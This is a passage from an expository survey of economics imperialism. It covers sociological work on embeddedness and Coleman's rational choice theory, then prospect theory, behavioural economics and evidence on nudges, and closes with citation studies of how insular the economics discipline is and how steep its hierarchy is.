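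Close ties helped only up to a point. Contractors did worst when their customers either scattered work among many contractors or gave nearly all of it to a few, and best when the customers did some of both. Uzzi estimated that risk was lowest when the customers' average score was about 0.26, close to the score of a manufacturer who divides work equally among four contractors. He suggested that firms dealing only with friends stop hearing about new ideas and opportunities, and may let loyalty or resentment override business sense.

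The union's records had no information on who liked or trusted whom, so Uzzi inferred close ties from concentrated orders, drawing on his interviews. But a contractor with one big customer may just have a steady order. Manufacturers may also have given more work to contractors that already looked likely to survive, and Uzzi acknowledged that a single year of failures couldn't establish the direction of causation. The finding that firms can rely too heavily on close ties is also less certain than the basic finding that these ties help. In his fullest model, neither of the two estimates behind it is statistically significant at the 5 percent level in the usual two-sided test.

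### What embeddedness leaves out

Uzzi wanted to improve the idea of embeddedness, whose core statement he called "conceptually vague". Almost any result fits the claim that personal relations sometimes help business and sometimes harm it. His study specified when ties help, which made the idea testable, at least for dressmakers. Other scholars used the word more loosely, and Granovetter himself later said he rarely used it any more because people had stretched it to mean almost anything.

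In 2001 the sociologist Greta Krippner argued that the idea also concedes too much to economists. If personal relations surround the market, the market itself must contain something that isn't social, and sociologists who study only the relations leave that part to economics. This is a fair description of much of the research, but not all of it. Granovetter's teacher Harrison White had proposed that producers set their output mainly by watching each other, not by estimating what customers want. Wayne Baker studied traders on the floor of a Chicago exchange and found that the size and shape of their networks affected how much prices fluctuated.

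Viviana Zelizer objected that Granovetter and White left out culture. In her work on life insurance, she had shown that many Americans in the early nineteenth century were repelled by the idea of putting a price on a death, and that insurers succeeded only after people came to see a policy as part of a good father's duty. Tracing who knew whom wouldn't explain that change.

### Coleman's rational choice sociology

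Coleman agreed with Granovetter that sociologists had neglected purposeful action, but he was much readier to use economists' models. In *Foundations of Social Theory* (1990), he set out how to explain one social fact by another. His example was Max Weber's claim that Protestantism encouraged capitalism. A full explanation has to show how Protestant teaching changed what individuals valued, how those values changed their economic behaviour, and how the behaviour of many people combined to produce a capitalist economy. Coleman thought sociologists usually neglected the last step. Even if many Protestants became thrifty, capitalism would develop only if some of them became employers and others agreed to work for them.

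Economists have a ready-made way to take that last step, because in a market the choices of many people combine into a price. Coleman extended this to things that people don't sell for money. In his basic model, each person starts with control over some things and has an interest in others, and they trade control until nobody wants to trade further. The value $v_j$ of a thing and the power $r_i$ of a person are then

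$$v_j = \sum_i x_{ij}\,r_i, \qquad r_i = \sum_j c_{ij}\,v_j,$$

where $x_{ij}$ is the share of person $i$'s interest that goes to thing $j$, and $c_{ij}$ is the share of thing $j$ that the person controls at the start. In words, a thing is valuable if powerful people want it, and people are powerful if they control valuable things.

Suppose Ruth is good at mathematics and controls who gets her help with homework, while Tom controls who may join his group of friends. Ruth puts 40 percent of her interest in her own time and 60 percent in the group. Tom puts 20 percent of his in her help and 80 percent in the group. Under the model's equations, control of the group is worth three times as much as control of the homework help, so Tom has three times Ruth's power. She trades 60 percent of the control over her help for 20 percent of the control over the group. The model derives power from what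 people want and control, which improves on asserting that Tom is powerful. But it doesn't explain why Ruth wants to join the group, and friendship may lose its value once people trade it.

Coleman also tried to explain norms, which many sociologists had taken as their starting point. Suppose a resident holds loud parties, and each of his ten neighbours would pay 2 dollars to sleep undisturbed and 5 dollars to avoid the unpleasantness of telling him to stop. Quiet is worth 20 dollars to them in all, but none of them will complain alone for a benefit of 2 dollars. If the other nine each show gratitude worth 50 cents, the complainer's benefit rises to 6.50 dollars, which outweighs the unpleasantness. Neighbours can reward the complainer this way only if they know each other.

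Coleman had already used this reasoning to explain differences between schools. In an American survey of the early 1980s, about 14 percent of pupils at public high schools dropped out, compared with 3 percent at Catholic schools and 12 percent at other private schools. Coleman argued that parents at Catholic schools often knew each other through church and could enforce common rules on their children. The figures fit the model, though families who choose a Catholic school may differ from others in ways the survey didn't measure. His explanation is also close to Granovetter's, since both depend on who knows whom.

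### Why it stayed a minority approach

Rational choice sociology had strong institutional support at Chicago. The sociology department gave Becker a joint appointment in 1983, and he and Coleman started a faculty seminar on rational choice that drew scholars from several disciplines. Becker later recalled that the seminar was far more successful than they had expected. Coleman founded the journal *Rationality and Society* in 1989 and became president of the American Sociological Association a few years later.

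Most sociologists still didn't adopt the approach. Many had learned to think of their discipline as the study of what rational choice leaves out, such as culture and the origins of people's wants, and Coleman's models took those wants as given. Those who wanted to study purposeful action could use network analysis without accepting utility functions and equilibrium. Granovetter called rational action "a good working hypothesis that should not easily be abandoned", but he objected that economists ignored people's social situation. The movement also lost its leader when Coleman died in 1995.

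The approach did better in parts of Europe. A Scandinavian journal's special issue on rational choice included Coleman's *The Impact of Gary Becker's Work on Sociology* (1993). In 1997 Richard Breen and John Goldthorpe proposed that families mainly want to keep their children from falling below their own social class. On their account, a doctor's child needs a university degree to stay level and a factory worker's child doesn't, so class differences in education can persist even when both families reason the same way.

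Sociologists borrowed particular ideas from economics much more readily than its whole approach. In a 1994 survey, Baron and Hannan found that sociologists were mainly interested in human capital theory and often criticized it. Paula England, for example, had tested the theory that women choose jobs in which time away from work does little harm to their later pay, and found that the jobs women usually held offered no such advantage. Baron and Hannan also complained that sociologists had begun to call almost every feature of social life a form of "capital". Those who use the word don't necessarily use the theory of investment that gives it meaning. Kalleberg (1995) concluded that economic theories had significantly influenced research on labour markets, inequality and organizations, while sociology had had relatively little effect on economics.

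### Was the new economic sociology a reaction to economists?

Granovetter and his allies became known as the new economic sociologists, and their field grew into one of the liveliest in American sociology. *Where Did the New Economic Sociology Come From?* (Convert and Heilbron, 2007) traced the field's origins through the careers and citations of 31 leading members and found clear signs of a reaction to economists. White said in 1978 that because Becker and others had begun to analyze sociological problems, sociologists should take on economic ones. Granovetter's 1985 article was largely an answer to Williamson.

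But much of the work had begun for other reasons. White developed network analysis in the 1960s to replace the theories then dominant in sociology, and his students first applied it to subjects such as cities, scientists and how women found abortionists. At Stony Brook, students with Marxist sympathies used it to study the power of banks by tracing which companies shared directors. In the early 1980s the network analysts never cited the sociologists of organizations who later joined them under the same label.

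Jobs were important too. American universities awarded 150 doctorates in sociology in 1960 and 734 in 1976. Then demand collapsed, and the number of undergraduates majoring in the subject fell from 36,000 in 1974 to 12,000 in 1985. Business schools were growing and wanted people who understood organizations. Nearly half of the 31 taught at a business school at some point. There they worked beside economists, some of whom dismissed their work. One sociologist recalled that this helped persuade them to "recapture" the study of the economy. Convert and Heilbron think that these jobs also made the sociologists' research less critical of business.

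Money from the Russell Sage Foundation, which supports social science, helped turn these scattered groups into a recognized field. The foundation contacted Granovetter in 1987 and later backed a seminar in New York and an 800-page handbook published in 1994. From 1986 on, the field's leading members cited a wider range of each other's work, but Convert and Heilbron found that these members mostly continued the same kinds of research. Economists' expansion gave the sociologists a common opponent and gave outsiders a reason to take an interest. It explains the new field's timing and combative tone better than its methods, which White and others had developed before most sociologists worried about Becker.

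## What happened when psychology moved into economics?

Psychologists gained more influence within economics than sociologists did. In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published a theory of risky choice in a leading economics journal. They and the economist Richard Thaler later founded behavioural economics as most economists now know it. Kahneman won the Nobel prize in economics in 2002 and Thaler in 2017. But economists adopted only some of psychologists' ideas, and scholars still disagree about which discipline changed the other more.

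### A gamble that expected utility can't explain

Kahneman and Tversky proposed prospect theory as an alternative to expected utility, the rule that Becker's offender follows when he weighs a crime against the chance of conviction. They asked students and university staff to choose between hypothetical gambles, with prizes in Israeli pounds. In one problem, people chose between a certain 3,000 pounds (about what a typical family then earned in a month) and an 80 percent chance of 4,000. Eighty percent of them took the certain 3,000. In another, they chose between a 25 percent chance of 3,000 and a 20 percent chance of 4,000, and 65 percent preferred the chance of 4,000.

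Expected utility can't explain someone who makes both of these choices. If winning nothing has a utility of zero, taking the certain 3,000 means that

$$u(3000) > 0.8\,u(4000).$$

Dividing both sides by four gives

$$0.25\,u(3000) > 0.2\,u(4000),$$

so the same person should also prefer the 25 percent chance of 3,000. This holds however much she dislikes risk.

Prospect theory makes two changes. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they have now, and they replace probabilities with decision weights. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman published a revised version and estimated its parameters. The value of a gain or loss $x$ is

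$$v(x) = \begin{cases} x^{0.88} & \text{for gains} \\ -2.25\,(-x)^{0.88} & \text{for losses,} \end{cases}$$

and the weight on a probability $p$ of a gain is

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{0.61}}{\left(p^{0.61} + (1-p)^{0.61}\right)^{1/0.61}}.$$

With these numbers, the theory predicts both choices:

| Option | Weight | Value of prize | Weight × value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 3,000 for certain | 1.00 | 1,148 | 1,148 |
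| 80% chance of 4,000 | 0.61 | 1,478 | 898 |
| 25% chance of 3,000 | 0.29 | 1,148 | 334 |
| 20% chance of 4,000 | 0.26 | 1,478 | 386 |

Going from certainty to 80 percent and going from 25 to 20 percent both cut the probability by a fifth, but the first lowers the weight people give the outcome by 39 percent and the second by only about 10 percent. People pay a lot for certainty and hardly notice a small change in the middle of the probability range. They also give too much weight to very small chances, which would help explain why the same person buys both lottery tickets and insurance.

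The value function is steeper for losses than for gains, so losing 100 dollars hurts 2.25 times as much as winning 100 dollars pleases. Kahneman and Tversky called this loss aversion. The function also curves the opposite way for losses, which can make people take risks to avoid them. When people had to choose between a certain loss of 3,000 pounds and an 80 percent chance of losing 4,000, 92 percent gambled.

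These results have held up well. Kai Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) repeated the 1979 problems with 4,098 people in 19 countries, changing little except the currency and the amounts. The original pattern appeared in 94 percent of the problems, though often more weakly, and 12 of 13 theoretical comparisons replicated. The choices were still hypothetical, and the replication tested the evidence behind the theory more than its equations. In 2021 Joshua Peterson and colleagues used machine learning on a far larger set of gambles. They recovered the main ideas of prospect theory but predicted choices better by letting the way people treat values and probabilities vary with the gamble.

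### Why economists listened

Psychologists had tried to change economics before. George Katona, a University of Michigan psychologist, was using the term "behavioural economics" by 1947, and in the 1950s Herbert Simon proposed that people have limited information and computing power, so they settle for an option that is good enough. Svorenčík and Truc (2022), in *A History of Behavioral Economics and its applications*, explain why neither built a lasting movement within economics. Katona relied on surveys and interviews and disdained models of people maximizing utility. Simon won a Nobel prize, but he rejected the standard theory entirely, and economists mostly cited the article of his closest to their own mathematics.

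Kahneman and Tversky kept expected utility as the standard of rational choice and measured how people departed from it, so economists could accept the evidence without giving up their idea of what people ought to do. Some economists tested psychologists' findings themselves. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic had found that people often prefer a near-certain small prize to a long shot at a bigger one, yet put a higher price on the long shot. In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to eliminate this result. They listed thirteen possible explanations, among them that earlier subjects had no money at stake and that the experimenters were psychologists, who had a reputation for deceiving people. They paid their subjects and ran the experiment outside the psychology department, but still found the same pattern.

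Thaler was good at finding cases that economists could not dismiss as outside their field. From 1987 to 1991 he wrote fourteen columns called "Anomalies" for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, which economists of all kinds read. The first was about why share prices tend to rise in January.

An experiment published in 1990 by Kahneman, Thaler and Jack Knetsch is a strong example of the method. They first had students trade tokens with a set cash value, and the number of trades was almost exactly what supply and demand predicted. They then gave mugs to half the students and let everyone trade again. Because the mugs were given out at random, about 11 of the 22 should have changed hands, but students traded only one to four in each of four rounds. Owners typically wanted about 5.25 dollars for a mug, while the others would pay about 2.25 to 2.75.

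Loss aversion explains the gap if owners see selling as a loss and buyers see the mug as a gain. The result also casts doubt on the strong version of the Coase theorem, because if people value a right more once they have it, the outcome of trading depends on who had it first. The tokens made it hard to attribute the gap to students misunderstanding markets. But in 2005 Plott and Kathryn Zeiler made the gap for mugs disappear by giving people more training and practice, so its size depends on the procedure.

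Foundation funding also helped. In 1984 the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation began a programme in behavioural economics, which the Russell Sage Foundation, also a backer of Granovetter's allies, later took over. The programme was originally meant to support both Simon's approach and Kahneman and Tversky's, but by 1985 the latter had become dominant. Its members doubted that accumulating anomalies would change economists' minds, so they worked on alternative models. When the programme ended in 1992, its director, Eric Wanner, reported that the field had "progressed beyond anomaly accumulation".

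The most successful of these models changed the standard one very little. In 1997 David Laibson used a simple formula for people who put things off:

$$U = u_0 + \beta\,(\delta u_1 + \delta^2 u_2 + \dots).$$

Here $u_0$ is today's utility, $\delta$ is ordinary patience, and $\beta$ is an extra discount on everything after today. Suppose an employee has a pension form that takes 6 units of effort to fill in and brings a later benefit worth 8. If $\beta$ is 0.7 and we ignore $\delta$, doing the form today is worth $-6 + 0.7 \times 8 = -0.4$, while doing it tomorrow is worth $0.7 \times (8 - 6) = 1.4$. He plans to do it tomorrow, but when tomorrow comes he makes the same calculation and puts it off again. If $\beta$ is 1, this is the model economists already had. Doing the form is then worth 2 on either day, so even slight impatience, with $\delta$ just below 1, leads him to do it today.

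Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt did something similar for fairness in 1999. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other either accepts or rejects the offer, which leaves both with nothing. A selfish person should accept any positive offer, but experiments since 1982 had found that many people refuse small ones. Fehr and Schmidt subtracted a penalty for inequality from each player's payoff. If being a dollar behind bothers someone as much as losing 50 cents, she rejects any offer under $2.50 out of $10.

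### The psychology that economists left out

Each of these models still assumes that people maximize something, and psychological ideas that didn't fit this form were harder to bring into economics. The 1979 version of prospect theory, for example, began with an editing stage in which people simplify a gamble before they evaluate it. The 1992 version left this stage out of the mathematics. It also no longer implied that people would choose an option plainly worse than another, an implication economists had found hard to accept.

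A larger omission, which Davis points to in *Economics Imperialism under the Impact of Psychology*, is that economists largely ignored a debate among psychologists about what heuristics, the rules of thumb people use to make decisions, are for. Researchers in Kahneman and Tversky's tradition mostly study how these rules lead people away from the rational choice. The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues think a simple rule can be the better way to decide when information is scarce and the future is uncertain. Davis argues that economists took up the first view because it leaves utility maximization in place as an ideal that good policy could bring people closer to, whereas Gigerenzer rejects that ideal.

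Davis draws the contrast too sharply, because Kahneman and Tversky also wrote that heuristics are generally useful. But economists did miss something by paying so little attention to Gigerenzer's side. An investor who divides her money equally among the available assets does none of the calculations prescribed by finance theory. In 2009 Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal compared this rule with 14 models for choosing the best portfolio, and none of the models consistently beat it on new data. The models had to estimate returns and risks from past prices, and the errors in those estimates outweighed the gains from optimizing. A researcher who treats every departure from the optimal formula as a bias would count the investor's rule as a mistake.

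Economists also ignored most of the older behavioural economics, including Katona's surveys of what consumers expected. Nathan Berg and Gigerenzer complained in 2010 that behavioural economists were practising "neoclassical economics in disguise", adding parameters to a utility function without asking how people actually decide. Laibson's formula fits that description, but it was still an improvement because it explains why people pay for help with self-control and why a deadline might make them better off.

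### Counting the citations

Behavioural economists cite less psychology than we would expect if psychologists had taken over part of economics. Braesemann (2019), in *How Behavioural Economics Relates to Psychology*, examined 122 articles in leading economics journals that cited at least two of the field's founding works. Articles from the 1980s contained about 20 references to psychology for every 100 to economics. Those published after 2010 contained about 5, and a growing number cited no psychology at all. Most of the 122 articles included a mathematical model, as economics articles generally do. In the wider citation network of 493 articles, six articles, all by prominent behavioural economists, drew more than 40 percent of the citations between the two disciplines.

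Braesemann concluded that a few established researchers had imported selected findings, which economists then debated among themselves. The falling share doesn't necessarily mean that psychology lost influence, because once an idea is in the economics literature, people can cite it there. Prospect theory, for example, appeared in an economics journal, so an economist who relies on it may never need to cite a psychology journal.

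Truc (2022), in *Interdisciplinary influences in behavioral economics*, found the same decline in individual articles, but total exchange between economics and psychology increased because economics as a whole grew so much. From the 2000s on, behavioural economists also turned to other disciplines, especially management studies. Their work still had stronger links to psychology than the average economics article did, though economists cite other disciplines very little.

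Researchers also moved between disciplines. Truc (2025), in *The Disciplinary Mobility of Core Behavioral Economists*, followed the careers of eight leading figures. Kahneman and Tversky moved towards the centre of economics, while some of the economists began publishing outside it. This freed them from some of the discipline's assumptions about how people ought to choose and let them propose more radical ideas, but it also weakened their ties to what most economists study. Svorenčík and Truc report that Fehr, Laibson and Colin Camerer had published more than half of their articles from the previous decade in journals outside economics. Matthew Rabin, another leader of the field, urged his colleagues to return to the core questions of economics.

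"Invasion" is therefore a poor description. Two psychologists entered economics with an economist's help, and economists then did most of the later work. Their success passes Lazear's test, because they changed what other economists did, but they didn't displace anyone the way financial economists displaced the old finance professors.

### Do nudges work?

Behavioural economists came to policy late. If people make systematic mistakes, governments might seem to have a reason to decide for them, but economists have traditionally thought that consumers should judge their own interests. Thaler and the law professor Cass Sunstein therefore presented their proposals "in the mildest possible manner", as Thaler later put it. Their *Nudge* (2008) recommended changing how choices are presented while forbidding nothing and barely changing what each option costs. A firm might enrol its workers in a pension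 plan unless they opt out, so that those who put off the paperwork still join. In 2017 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development counted 202 institutions that applied behavioural research to public policy.

Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos (2022) compared nudges in academic journals with those that governments had tried. They obtained all the trials run by two large American "nudge units" and analysed 126 of them, covering 23 million people. Most tested changes such as a reworded letter or a reminder. In the journals, the average nudge raised the share of people who did what the designers wanted by 8.7 percentage points, a third more than without the nudge. In the government trials, it raised the share by 1.4 points, or 8 percent.

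DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 percent of the gap to selective publication, which small samples make worse. Suppose 20 percent of people normally reply to a letter, and a trial sends the old and new versions to 500 people each. The difference in reply rates has to be about 5 points to be statistically significant. If journals publish only significant results, a nudge with a true effect of 1.4 points is published only if chance inflates its measured effect to at least three times that size. With 10,000 people in each group, a difference of 1.1 points is enough. Most of the remaining gap came from differences in the kinds of nudges tested in the two sets of trials.

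Publication bias was also central to a dispute over a larger collection of studies. Stephanie Mertens and colleagues (2022) combined more than 450 estimates from over 200 studies and put the average effect of nudges at 0.43 standard deviations, which would move an average person ahead of two thirds of those who got no nudge. They found signs of publication bias and estimated that the true figure could be as low as 0.08 if the bias was severe. Maximilian Maier and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the data in a reply titled "No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias". Averaging over several models of publication bias, they estimated an effect of 0.04, with a range that included zero.

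The title goes too far if it is applied to nudging in general. On the same scale, the 1.4-point effect in the government trials is about 0.05, almost exactly what Maier and colleagues estimated. DellaVigna and Linos could distinguish this small effect from zero because their data covered millions of people and had no missing trials. Rewording a letter costs almost nothing, so 1,400 extra replies per 100,000 letters may well be worth having. The average also combines very different kinds of nudge. Mertens and colleagues found that changing the structure of a choice, such as its default, had larger effects than giving people information, and Maier and colleagues also found that effects varied a great deal.

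Defaults are the best case for nudging, but even their effects are smaller over time than the first studies suggested. In 2001 Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea reported that automatic enrolment raised the share of new workers in one American firm's pension plan from 49 to 86 percent. James Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) followed nine such plans for longer. Many workers left their jobs and withdrew the money, and others would have joined later anyway. In the long run, automatic enrolment raised saving by only about 0.6 percent of income.

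Governments don't always use what works, either. DellaVigna, Woojin Kim and Linos (2024) followed up on 73 trials in 30 American cities and found that the cities had adopted the tested nudge after 27 percent of them. The strength of the evidence made little difference to adoption. Cities were much more likely to keep a change to a letter they already sent than to start sending a new one.

Nick Chater and George Loewenstein, who had both worked on such policies, raised a more serious worry in 2022. They called the results "disappointingly modest" and argued that nudges had drawn attention away from systemic changes such as taxes and regulation. A government that sends households a letter about their energy use may feel less pressure to tax carbon. This is plausible but harder to measure than the effect of a letter, because nobody can observe which laws a government would have passed without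 the nudges.

### Reverse imperialism

Ambrosino, Cedrini and Davis (2023), in *Today's Economics*, use behavioural economics as an example of "reverse imperialisms", in which other disciplines establish themselves inside economics. They divide the recent history of economics into three stages. Economists first had a unified theory and exported it. Other social sciences then moved in and opened its basic assumptions to challenge. Economics is now a collection of specialities that began elsewhere, and economists may no longer recognize it as one discipline.

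Heisse (2024), in *Whither economics imperialism?*, replies that economic imperialism never stopped. She follows the economist Ben Fine, who also describes three stages but considers all of them imperialist. In the first, Becker's generation treated marriage or crime as if it were a perfect market. In the second, their successors explained institutions as responses to imperfect markets. In the third, today's economists suspend an assumption such as full rationality when it gets in their way, but still measure everything else against it. Heisse thinks imperialism continues under the name of interdisciplinarity. The important question for her is who decides what a new field includes and which methods it uses, and she thinks economists decided both in behavioural economics.

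Her best evidence is the psychology they left out. Davis had made much the same point in his earlier article, where he argued that economists "domesticate" ideas from other disciplines by choosing the versions that suit them. He also described how behavioural economists then applied this domesticated psychology to development economics. They argued that poor people have the same biases as everyone else but less room for error, and proposed better defaults for saving or for using bed nets against malaria. Davis objected that such advice imposes the values of rich, liberal countries. This objection is weak for bed nets, since people in almost any culture want to avoid malaria, but stronger for saving, where someone who seems to lack self-control may be meeting her obligations to relatives.

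It is hard to see what economists could borrow from psychology that would count against Heisse's account, a weakness Green and Shapiro would have recognized. In her account, economists who ignore psychology are being insular, and those who adopt it are suspending an assumption in order to expand. But she is right that Ambrosino and colleagues offer little evidence for a loss of identity and rely heavily on an analogy with a novel by Luigi Pirandello. First-year students still learn standard microeconomics, and economists outside the mainstream still rarely publish in the leading journals.

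Ambrosino, Cedrini and Davis (2026) reply in *Economics imperialism* that they never said economics is already pluralistic or that its mainstream takes dissenters seriously. They maintain that other disciplines are changing economics in ways that aren't a new form of imperialism, and they call Heisse's position the "everything holds together" thesis. Both sides accept that economists learned from psychologists and that the mainstream remains dominant, but they disagree about whether a discipline that borrows on its own terms has really changed. Ambrosino and colleagues would have a stronger case if economists had also adopted Gigerenzer's rules of thumb, which don't involve maximizing a utility function.

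## How insular is economics, and what is its standing based on?

Most of the evidence on how far economists read other disciplines comes from counting citations. A discipline's insularity is the degree to which it cites and uses only its own work. An extramural citation is one it receives from another discipline. Other social scientists cite economists much more than economists cite them, as critics of economic imperialism would expect, although the size of the gap depends on the study and its counting method.

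### What citation counts miss

Researchers measure insularity by assigning journals to disciplines and calculating the share of a discipline's references that go to its own journals. This method leaves out most books. When an economist cites *Foundations of Social Theory*, by the sociologist James Coleman, the citation doesn't count. Sociologists and political scientists publish more of their important work in books than economists do, so these counts probably understate how much economists draw on their work.

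Large disciplines also seem insular even if their members have no preference for work in their own field. Suppose economists have written 900 papers and sociologists 300, and everyone picks references at random from all 1,200. Economists would then cite economics in 75 percent of their references, while sociologists would cite sociology in only 25 percent of theirs.

Citation counts also don't distinguish agreement from criticism. Granovetter cited Williamson to disagree with him, but the citation still counts as economics influencing sociology.

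### Three leading journals

*The Superiority of Economists* (Fourcade, Ollion and Algan, 2015) made the best-known case that economics is unusually insular. It quoted 1997 figures that Jerry Jacobs had taken from the US National Science Foundation, based on a sample of the most cited journals in each field. In economics, 81 percent of citations were to work in the same field, compared with 59 percent in political science, 53 percent in anthropology and 52 percent in sociology.

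They also counted the references in each discipline's flagship journal from 2000 to 2009. The table gives the percentage that went to the top 25 journals in each field.

| Citing journal | Economics | Political science | Sociology |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| *American Economic Review* | 40.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| *American Political Science Review* | 4.1 | 17.5 | 1.0 |
| *American Sociological Review* | 2.3 | 2.0 | 22 |

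The sociologists gave economics nearly eight times the share of their references that the economists gave sociology. But the rows cover only 41 percent of the economics journal's references and 26 percent of the sociology journal's. The rest went to books, less prominent journals and other fields.

Fourcade and colleagues also counted citations to well-known scholars. In the same decade, the *American Sociological Review* cited Becker 41 times and the econometrician James Heckman 25 times. The *American Economic Review* cited Granovetter four times and Pierre Bourdieu, the most cited name in American sociology, once.

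A 2006 survey asked American professors whether "interdisciplinary knowledge is better than knowledge obtained by a single discipline". Among economists, 57 percent disagreed, compared with 28 percent of political scientists, 25 percent of sociologists and 9 percent of psychologists. Finance professors, whose field economists had largely taken over, were the most likely to agree. The survey sampled only 100 people in each field, and 44 percent of the economists replied, so chance alone could move their figure by 15 points either way. The gap between economists and sociologists is too wide to be just chance, but the people who replied may not have been typical. An economist could also learn a lot from psychology and still reject such a sweeping statement.

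### Who cites economics?

Angrist, Azoulay and colleagues (2020), in *Inside Job or Deep Impact?*, replied that economics is not uniquely insular and that its influence on other disciplines has grown. They used citations from 1970 to 2015 between economics and 16 other disciplines, and gave more weight to journals that matter more within their own field. The share of discipline $d$'s citations that goes to discipline $d'$ is

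$$s_{dd'} = \sum_j w_j\, s_{jd'},$$

where $s_{jd'}$ is the share of journal $j$'s citations that goes to $d'$, and the weight $w_j$ depends on how often $d$'s flagship journal cites $j$. Suppose the flagship gives half its citations to a journal that never cites sociology, and a quarter each to two journals that give sociology 2 and 4 percent of their citations. The weighted share is 1.5 percent, whereas a simple average of the three journals would be 2 percent.

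In the 2017 working paper version, economics was the most cited social science in seven of the 16 disciplines and roughly tied for first in two more. Its share of citations had grown in fields as distant as public health, to about 2 percent, and computer science, to about 1 percent. By 2015, nearly 70 percent of other social sciences' citations to economics went to empirical papers. Computer scientists and operations researchers mostly cited theory.

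Economists had also begun to cite other social sciences more. By the end of the period, they gave about 2.5 percent of their citations to political science and a little over 1 percent each to psychology and sociology. Since about 1990, they had cited the other social sciences more than psychologists had. Even so, Angrist and colleagues accepted that economics had historically been "the least outward-looking social science".

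Angrist and colleagues didn't separate citations that reject a work from those that adopt it, and argued that even a hostile citation is a sign of influence, because the critic thought the work worth answering. This is reasonable if influence means attention, but a sociologist who cites Becker's model of marriage to reject it hasn't adopted the model.

Defining a discipline by its journals also means that some psychology is counted as economics. The study classifies Kahneman and Tversky's article on prospect theory as economics because it appeared in *Econometrica*, so a psychologist who cites it adds to the measured influence of economics on psychology. Psychologists' citations to economics more than doubled after the early 2000s, and some of that increase may come from psychologists citing other psychologists.

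### Why the studies disagree

*The interdisciplinarity of economics* (Truc, Santerre and colleagues, 2023) covered thousands of journals going back to the 1950s. It found that economics had been uniquely insular for most of that time but opened up quickly after the 1990s, mainly by citing more management and environmental science and, to a lesser degree, other social sciences and the humanities. Economics and management were still the least outward-looking of the social sciences and humanities, and the most influential economics journals had contributed little to the change.

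Their corpus contained 384 economics journals and 160 sociology journals. If everyone cited at random and journals were of equal size, sociologists would direct 2.4 times as large a share of their citations to economics as economists would to sociology. Fourcade and colleagues found a ratio of nearly eight between the flagship journals, even though they limited each field to 25 journals, so the difference in field size explains at most part of the gap.

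The three studies contradict each other less than their titles suggest. Fourcade and colleagues mainly compared economics with sociology and political science, the two most outward-looking social sciences in Angrist and colleagues' data. Angrist and colleagues also included psychology, which cited the other social sciences less than economics did. Truc and colleagues counted citations to all other disciplines, including psychiatry, neurology and education, for which Angrist and colleagues had no separate categories. Many of psychologists' citations probably go to those fields. By Truc and colleagues' measure, psychology is more open than economics, even if psychologists seldom cite sociologists.

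The studies also calculate their percentages from different totals. In the table of flagship journals, 0.3 percent of all the economists' references are to sociology. If we count only references to the three lists of top journals, sociology's share rises to 0.7 percent, while economics' share of the sociologists' references rises from 2.3 to 8.7 percent. Angrist and colleagues likewise counted only references whose discipline they could identify, so their percentages aren't directly comparable with those of Fourcade and colleagues.

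### Open at the edges, closed at the centre

The newest measurement helps explain how economics could become more open while its leading journals did not. In *Self-referentiality and asymmetric knowledge flows between journals. The case of economics*, Baccini and Debernardi (2026) analyzed about 258,000 articles from 707 journals. They divided the journals into 34 groups using a map from *Exploring the Shape of Economics* (2025) based on shared topics, references, authors and editors. Across all the journals, the share of references that stayed within economics fell from 59.6 percent in 2006–2008 to 54.2 percent in 2019–2021.

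The share was above 80 percent by the end and rising in a core group of 33 leading journals, which includes the "top five" general journals and those of the American Economic Association. Jacobs reported a figure close to this, 81 percent, for 1997, also using highly cited journals.

Baccini and Debernardi suggest that the opening may largely reflect the growth of applied fields. For example, if 80 percent of core journals' references and 50 percent of applied journals' references are to economics, and the applied journals' share of all references rises from a half to three quarters, the average falls from 65 to 57.5 percent, even though the percentage within each group stays the same. This can't be the whole explanation, because most of the groups outside the core became more open.

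They also found that every other group relied more on the core than the core relied on it, and they read this as a hierarchy. The pattern arises partly because a general journal has to divide its references among many specialities, while specialists in all of them cite the same few general journals. Their suggestion that the core united to defend itself against criticism after the 2008 financial crisis is speculative, since they compared only three periods and looked at no other discipline.

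The share of references within economics also depends heavily on how economics is defined. In 2019–2021 it was 50.2 percent with Truc and colleagues' shorter list of journals, compared with 54.2 percent in their main estimate. With a broader classification of cited journals, it was at least 10 points higher than the main estimate. But the share fell over time under all three definitions. The omission of books matters less here than in a study of sociology, since books made up only 3.5 percent of economists' references in the last period.

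### A steep hierarchy

Economists agree to an unusual extent about what good economics is, though they disagree about politics. Graduate programmes teach much the same material, often from the same textbooks. On panels that award fellowships across disciplines, economists tend to apply the same standards and vote together. Fourcade and colleagues point out that this uniformity could result from consensus or control, and that each strengthens the other. If a few people run the leading journals, young economists have a reason to adopt their idea of good work, and the resulting agreement makes those people's judgments easier to accept.

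Hiring depends on department prestige in every discipline, but a comparison of seven, including mathematics, found the strongest link in economics. Economics departments commonly rank their own students before presenting them to employers, which many sociologists would find objectionable. The elite also runs the American Economic Association, where usually only one candidate stands for president-elect. From 2010 to 2014, 72 percent of the elected members of its council came from the top five departments, compared with 20 percent in the sociologists' association and 12 percent in the political scientists'.

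Between 2003 and 2012, Harvard graduates made up 20.5 percent of the authors in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, which Harvard edits, and MIT graduates another 16.4 percent. These shares may be high because in-house authors submit more papers there, or because the best economists gather at the best departments. But the *American Journal of Sociology*, edited at Chicago, showed no such preference for in-house authors, and only 1.4 percent of its authors worked there.

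In *Network analysis of “top-five” economics journals*, Galofré-Vilà (2026) examined 7,628 articles published between 2000 and 2024. Harvard, MIT and Chicago kept a disproportionate share of the most cited papers even as the journals moved from theory towards empirical work, especially on development, labour and public finance. A top-five article can decide whether a young economist gets a permanent job, so it is a considerable risk for one to spend years learning from anthropologists.

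### What the standing rests on

Economists often attribute their standing to better tools and more able students. The Harvard economist Richard Freeman wrote in 1999 that sociologists and political scientists "know less than we do, or so we believe". In 2012, American college economics teachers earned an average of $103,000, compared with $76,000 for sociology teachers. This gap might seem to support the economists' view, and it is the kind of market test that Lazear liked.

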